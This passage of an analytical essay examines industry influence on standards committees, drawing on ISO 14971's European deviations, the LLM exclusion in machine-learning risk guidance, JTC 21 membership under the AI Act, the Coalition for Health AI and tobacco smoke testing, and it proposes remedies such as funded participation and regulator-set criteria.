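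National voting may not correct the imbalance either. If 20 countries approve a text but the same few multinational companies supplied most of the experts on their mirror committees, the votes contain much less independent information than 20 separate judgments would. For the same reason, 300 test summaries from 30 wards provide less information than 300 independent summaries.

Manufacturers can properly have a strong presence on a committee, because they know how their products fail and a committee without them could write requirements that no one can meet. But the balance rule is based on seats and the consensus rule on objections, so a committee can satisfy both even when some members can't take part. Standards bodies could test participation better by recording attendance, comments and votes by interest category and publishing them with the standard. They could also require a minimum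 number of votes from each category before approval. In the invented committee, requiring votes from at least three members of each category would have stopped the ballot, since only one hospital member voted. Someone would also have to pay for the doctors' time, or the committee would never finish.

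## Industry influence on standards in practice

In the invented committee, the manufacturers wrote the draft because nobody else had the time. With real committees, it is fairly easy to find out that companies took part but much harder to find out what difference they made, because most committee papers are private. Cigarette testing is the main exception, because lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release their internal files.

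### The European objection to ISO 14971

In October 2010, national standards bodies finished a routine review of ISO 14971 and confirmed the standard by a broad majority. A month later, the European Commission formally objected to the use of the European edition under the device directives then in force. The European standards body CEN left the requirements unchanged but republished the standard in 2012 with new annexes listing seven "content deviations", places where the standard departed from the law or seemed to.

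Industry and the notified bodies answered in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Notified bodies are organisations that manufacturers pay to check higher-risk devices before they go on sale in Europe.

| Subject | ISO 14971 (2007 text) | The law, according to the 2012 annexes | The 2014 reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may discard them | Reduce every risk and weigh it against the benefit | Record every risk and its controls in the file |
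| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer sets the threshold | Reduce all risks as far as possible before applying any threshold | Accept a risk if death or serious harm is unlikely; otherwise reduce it to the level in recognised standards or the state of the art |
| Cost | Reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for cost | Reduce it "as far as possible", whatever the cost | Cost always matters, but never trade safety for business; document the stopping point |
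| Benefit-risk analysis | Needed only if a risk fails the criteria | Always needed, for each risk and for all together | Always needed for all together; for single risks, only if they fail |
| Kinds of control | Stop once the risk is acceptable | Apply every kind, unless another adds no safety | Consider every kind; stop once the risk is acceptable |
| Safe design | Term left undefined | Covers design and construction | Agreed |
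| Information for users | Counts as a risk control | Does not reduce the risk | Instructions count; statements of remaining risk don't |

The rows on acceptable risk and cost mattered most. The drafter's team scored the omission of steroid tablets from a summary, which kills 0.9 patients a year, at 4 on its matrix and accepted the risk. Under the Commission's reading, the team would have had to look for another control, such as a program that flags a missing steroid, and could not have used the price as a reason to refuse. Under the 2014 reply, it could have stopped looking for controls, because any one summary is unlikely to cause a death.

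The reply made a good argument about cost. The directive's preamble told readers to interpret the risk-reduction requirements in light of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. The Commission's reading also had no obvious stopping point. Having a second doctor spend 15 minutes checking every summary would take 25,000 hours a year and catch some errors that the first doctor missed, and a third doctor would catch a few more.

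The reply was much weaker on acceptable risk because it gave the decision back to the manufacturer, the arrangement the Commission had objected to. The paper lists 18 members of the group that wrote it, twelve from manufacturers or their trade associations and six from notified bodies. Three, including van Vroonhoven, worked for Philips, and nobody represented patients, hospitals or regulators. The title page states that the Commission had not accepted the paper.

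Both sides then compromised. The EU's 2017 device regulations kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which limited how much risk reduction manufacturers had to do. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits in every case, whereas the 2007 edition required this only if the risk failed the criteria. Van Vroonhoven describes the outcome as the law aligning with the accepted risk management framework, but this omits how much the standard had changed.

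BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that the first European adoption of the 2019 text had no annexes comparing it with the law. A 2021 amendment added the annexes, and Critical Catalyst's *Amendment to the European Standard for Risk Management of Medical Devices* confirms that they list no deviations. The Commission has since accepted the amended edition as a harmonised standard.

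The correction therefore came from a regulator that could deny the text legal effect, a month after the national bodies had voted to keep it. It applied only in Europe, so manufacturers selling elsewhere could keep using the 2007 edition without the annexes.

### Three explanations for the LLM exclusion

Philips had a larger role in the machine learning guidance. Van Vroonhoven led the working group, and Baird, the company's head of global software standards, was a member. Schmitt reports that Baird calls the guidance and its American source text his "kids". Philips also has a commercial interest in the excluded technology, since it took software that drafts radiology conclusions through the AI Airlock.

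None of this shows that anyone at Philips wanted the exclusion. There are three plausible explanations for it.

The group may have refused, out of caution, to endorse controls that nobody had shown to work on LLMs. The poor fit between the advice and LLMs supports this, as do Baird's doubts about incomplete lists. But the group gave no reasons, and a cautious committee could have explained them in a sentence.

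The lack of a published hazard table for LLMs can suit sellers, because a regulator's reviewers have no table to base questions on and each company draws up its own list. A large company with experienced regulatory staff may find that easier than a start-up would. But the lack of a table also hurts the developers who, according to Friedman, are avoiding regulated products until the rules are clearer. No known comment, vote or letter shows a company asking for the exclusion.

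The group started from a text that predates the spread of generative AI, and it excluded generative AI only after the first ballot, when the project was already late. The second draft still named generative AI in its introduction, so the exclusion looks more like a late change to the scope than a settled policy.

Timing explains why the guidance has no chapter on LLMs, and caution explains why the group formally excluded them. Together they account for everything on the public record, so there is no need to assume that the group was protecting sellers, though that remains possible. Committees have to respond to every ballot comment, so the file from the first ballot should show whether a country asked for the exclusion and what reason it gave. ISO could settle the matter by publishing that file.

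The group also started from a text with input from outside industry. According to TechNation, the full AAMI committee that approved the 2022 report had clinical, regulatory and information technology expertise, and risk specialists at BSI reviewed it. But a small task force wrote the draft, and reviewers are better at correcting what a draft says than at noticing what it leaves out.

### Who sits on the European AI committee

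CEN and CENELEC created the Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021, and it is now writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Neither body publishes a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who described themselves, or whom others described, as taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people:

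| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four people, while most European companies had only one and Philips had two.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It put the committee's membership at more than 200. But a year later, it cited the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

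Non-response weakens the survey. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), 146 of 195 eligible people answered. If, for example, 74 of the respondents (just over half) came from outside industry, the outside share of all eligible people could be as low as 38% or as high as 63%, depending on how many of the 49 who didn't answer worked in industry.

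The two counts may also differ in how they treat consultants. If the committee's survey counted self-employed consultants as "independent", that group could include the 24 consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry. Without them, Corporate Europe Observatory's industry share falls from 55% to 38%. Neither count shows who the consultants' clients are, which matters more than how the consultants are classified.

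Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. National delegations vote on the drafts, and the campaign group found that industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch AI committee, while only two of the 89 members in the United Kingdom came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. The account is anonymous and comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, but a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC described something similar on the record.

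The clearest evidence of what companies wanted comes from the work on quality management. According to an expert on both JTC 21 and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard whose editor worked for Microsoft. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation. The same expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged this definition until the AI Act made it an issue.

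The companies did not succeed. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, partly because of its definition of risk, and JTC 21 wrote its own text. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but the delay also left companies without a standard to follow.

The national bodies then rejected the new draft, prEN 18286, in a public enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed both tests for approval, which are based on the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. ETUC reports 1,288 comments. The result is good evidence that national bodies do vote no, but it doesn't show whether the opponents wanted a stricter standard or a lighter one.

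Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, release meeting minutes and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that draft standards are not part of EU law until the Commission cites them, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public should see minutes and lists of participants.

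The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more transparent.

### The Coalition for Health AI

Critics of the committees in Europe fear that large companies will make the rules too weak, while critics of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in the United States feared that large companies would make the rules there too demanding for their smaller rivals.

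CHAI is a non-profit that develops voluntary good practice for AI in health care. It describes itself as "industry-led" and claims 5,000 members, including more than 200 health systems and more than 100 professional and patient groups (CHAI slides in Orr-Ewing, 2025). Its backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reported roughly 15 working groups, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft.

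CHAI had planned a network of assurance laboratories to test AI products. A fixed testing cost falls hardest on small companies. If a test cost $500,000, it would add $5 to each summary for a start-up that drafts 100,000 summaries a year, and one cent for a company that drafts 50 million. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, expected the arrangement to give big technology companies control over who could enter the market. a16z had its own interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups.

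The Trump administration made a similar charge in 2025. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, then the deputy health secretary and the FDA commissioner, accused the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing" to CHAI and its Big Tech backers. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, accused CHAI of trying to build a "regulatory cartel". According to OR Manager (2025), CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that CHAI brings interested parties together and is not a regulator.

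The leadership of the working groups supports the claim that large companies had a strong position. The evidence that they had regulatory power is much weaker, and O'Neill himself told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. The critics didn't identify a passage in a CHAI guide that a company had shaped to hurt a competitor. The laboratories would have been the best test of the charge, but CHAI scrapped them. The FDA ended its close involvement, so a change of government acted as the check on CHAI, rather than a rule about who sits on its committees.

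### Cigarette testing

The best-documented case of industry capture in ISO is its tobacco committee, TC 126, which writes the methods laboratories use to measure tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. Under the usual method, a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. It leaves open the holes that manufacturers put in the filters of "light" cigarettes to let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers often cover these holes with their lips or fingers, and they puff harder and more often to get the nicotine they want. A cigarette with a low machine reading can therefore give a smoker much more tar than the machine measured.

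In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach (2001) traced the tobacco industry's role in ISO standards through company files that became public after lawsuits in the United States. CORESTA, a research organisation supported by the industry, did much of the science and proposed methods that became ISO standards. Bialous and Yach concluded that results from these methods could not support health claims, and urged health groups to join ISO's work through their national standards bodies.

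European law limits tar to 10 milligrams a cigarette and specifies the ISO method for measuring it. Canada developed a more intense test, which takes 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds with the filter's ventilation holes covered and draws about three times as much smoke a minute as the ISO method. The World Health Organization's laboratory network adopted that approach. ISO published its own intense method in 2018, decades after the first "light" cigarettes, but the EU limits continued to use the older ISO method.

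This evidence of capture is much stronger than the evidence in the other cases because it includes the companies' own files. It also shows that a biased test can still be accurate. Laboratories that follow the ISO method get consistent results, but those results are misleading because the machine doesn't smoke like a person.

A test for discharge summaries could go wrong in the same way if a committee chose to count fabrications per sentence and ignore omissions. In Asgari and colleagues' study, that measure would give a reassuring 1.47%, although the average note had 0.64 major omissions. Every laboratory could reproduce the figure, and only a reader who knew the subject well would notice that it excluded omissions.

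### The case for industry on committees

Committees need members from industry, because an outside doctor could read hundreds of faulty summaries without guessing that the drafting software cuts the oldest notes when a record is too long. The Commission made a similar argument when it refused to hold JTC 21 to the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI systems.

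Industry interests also differ. CHAI's critics included investors in start-ups, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management. A manufacturer that already tests carefully may want a strict standard because the standard would raise competitors' costs.

Regulators can act as a check too. Seven Commission officials are registered observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. Observers can't vote and don't write the text, but the committee knows that the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standards. ISO/TS 24971-2 had no such check, because no law depended on it.

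There seems to be no study that measures, across many standards, whether committees with more industry members write weaker ones. Such a study would be hard to do because companies send the most people to the committees whose rules would cost them most, so the subject of a standard affects both the committee's membership and the standard's strictness.

The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where a systematic review in the *BMJ* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) pooled studies of clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were about 26% more likely to favour the drug or device they discussed. The estimate for guidelines, which most resemble standards, was the same size, but there were too few guidelines to rule out chance.

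The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also allows a rough comparison between two committees. The definition of organisational risk passed unchallenged in the international committee, where interviewees said large companies were even more dominant, and failed in the European one. But the European committee also had to satisfy a law, and the Commission was watching it, so the difference in outcome may not be due to membership.

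### Remedies

**Paying for other people's time** addresses the problem in the invented committee most directly. The EU already does this for four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind. This funding has enabled the consumer body to place experts in every JTC 21 working group and the trade unions to lead JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness.

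But these organisations have no vote and no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees that write texts like ISO/TS 24971-2. The cost of including patients and doctors would be modest. If a group of five patient representatives and doctors each gave 20 days a year at €800 a day, they would cost €80,000 a year before travel, or about €190,000 over the 29 months that the machine learning guidance took.

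Disclosing experts' employers is a relatively easy reform. The online platform for JTC 21 shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission can't look up who employs them. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations when they use information from meetings. The Commission's argument about conflicts of interest supports letting company experts take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are. Industry's 2014 paper on ISO 14971 shows that disclosure is practical, since it listed its members with their companies or trade associations.

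Names alone would achieve little, however. Readers already know that van Vroonhoven and Baird work for Philips, but they can't tell from this why the guidance excludes LLMs. Publishing each ballot comment with its author and the committee's response would be more useful, and consultants should have to name the client paying for their time.

Having regulators write the acceptance criteria would change the most. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. ISO 14971 leaves the criteria to manufacturers because devices vary so much, but that reason is much weaker when the criteria cover one narrow kind of product. A regulator could set a maximum rate of critical omissions for all discharge-summary software, and manufacturers and engineers could work out how to meet it.

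The EU could do something similar under the AI Act, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no plans to do so at present but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The 2012 dispute is a warning that regulators' criteria can be unclear, because nobody could tell when a manufacturer had met the regulator's criterion of "as far as possible".

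Industry can also influence a clear numerical limit through the method used to measure it. A regulator set the 10-milligram limit on cigarette tar, but the industry had helped to shape the method for measuring tar. If a regulator limited critical omissions to 0.07% of drafts, it would also have to specify which patients' records to use, which omissions are critical, and who counts them. Companies should help to design that test, but the regulator should make the final decision on it, and people with no product to sell should check it against real hospital records.
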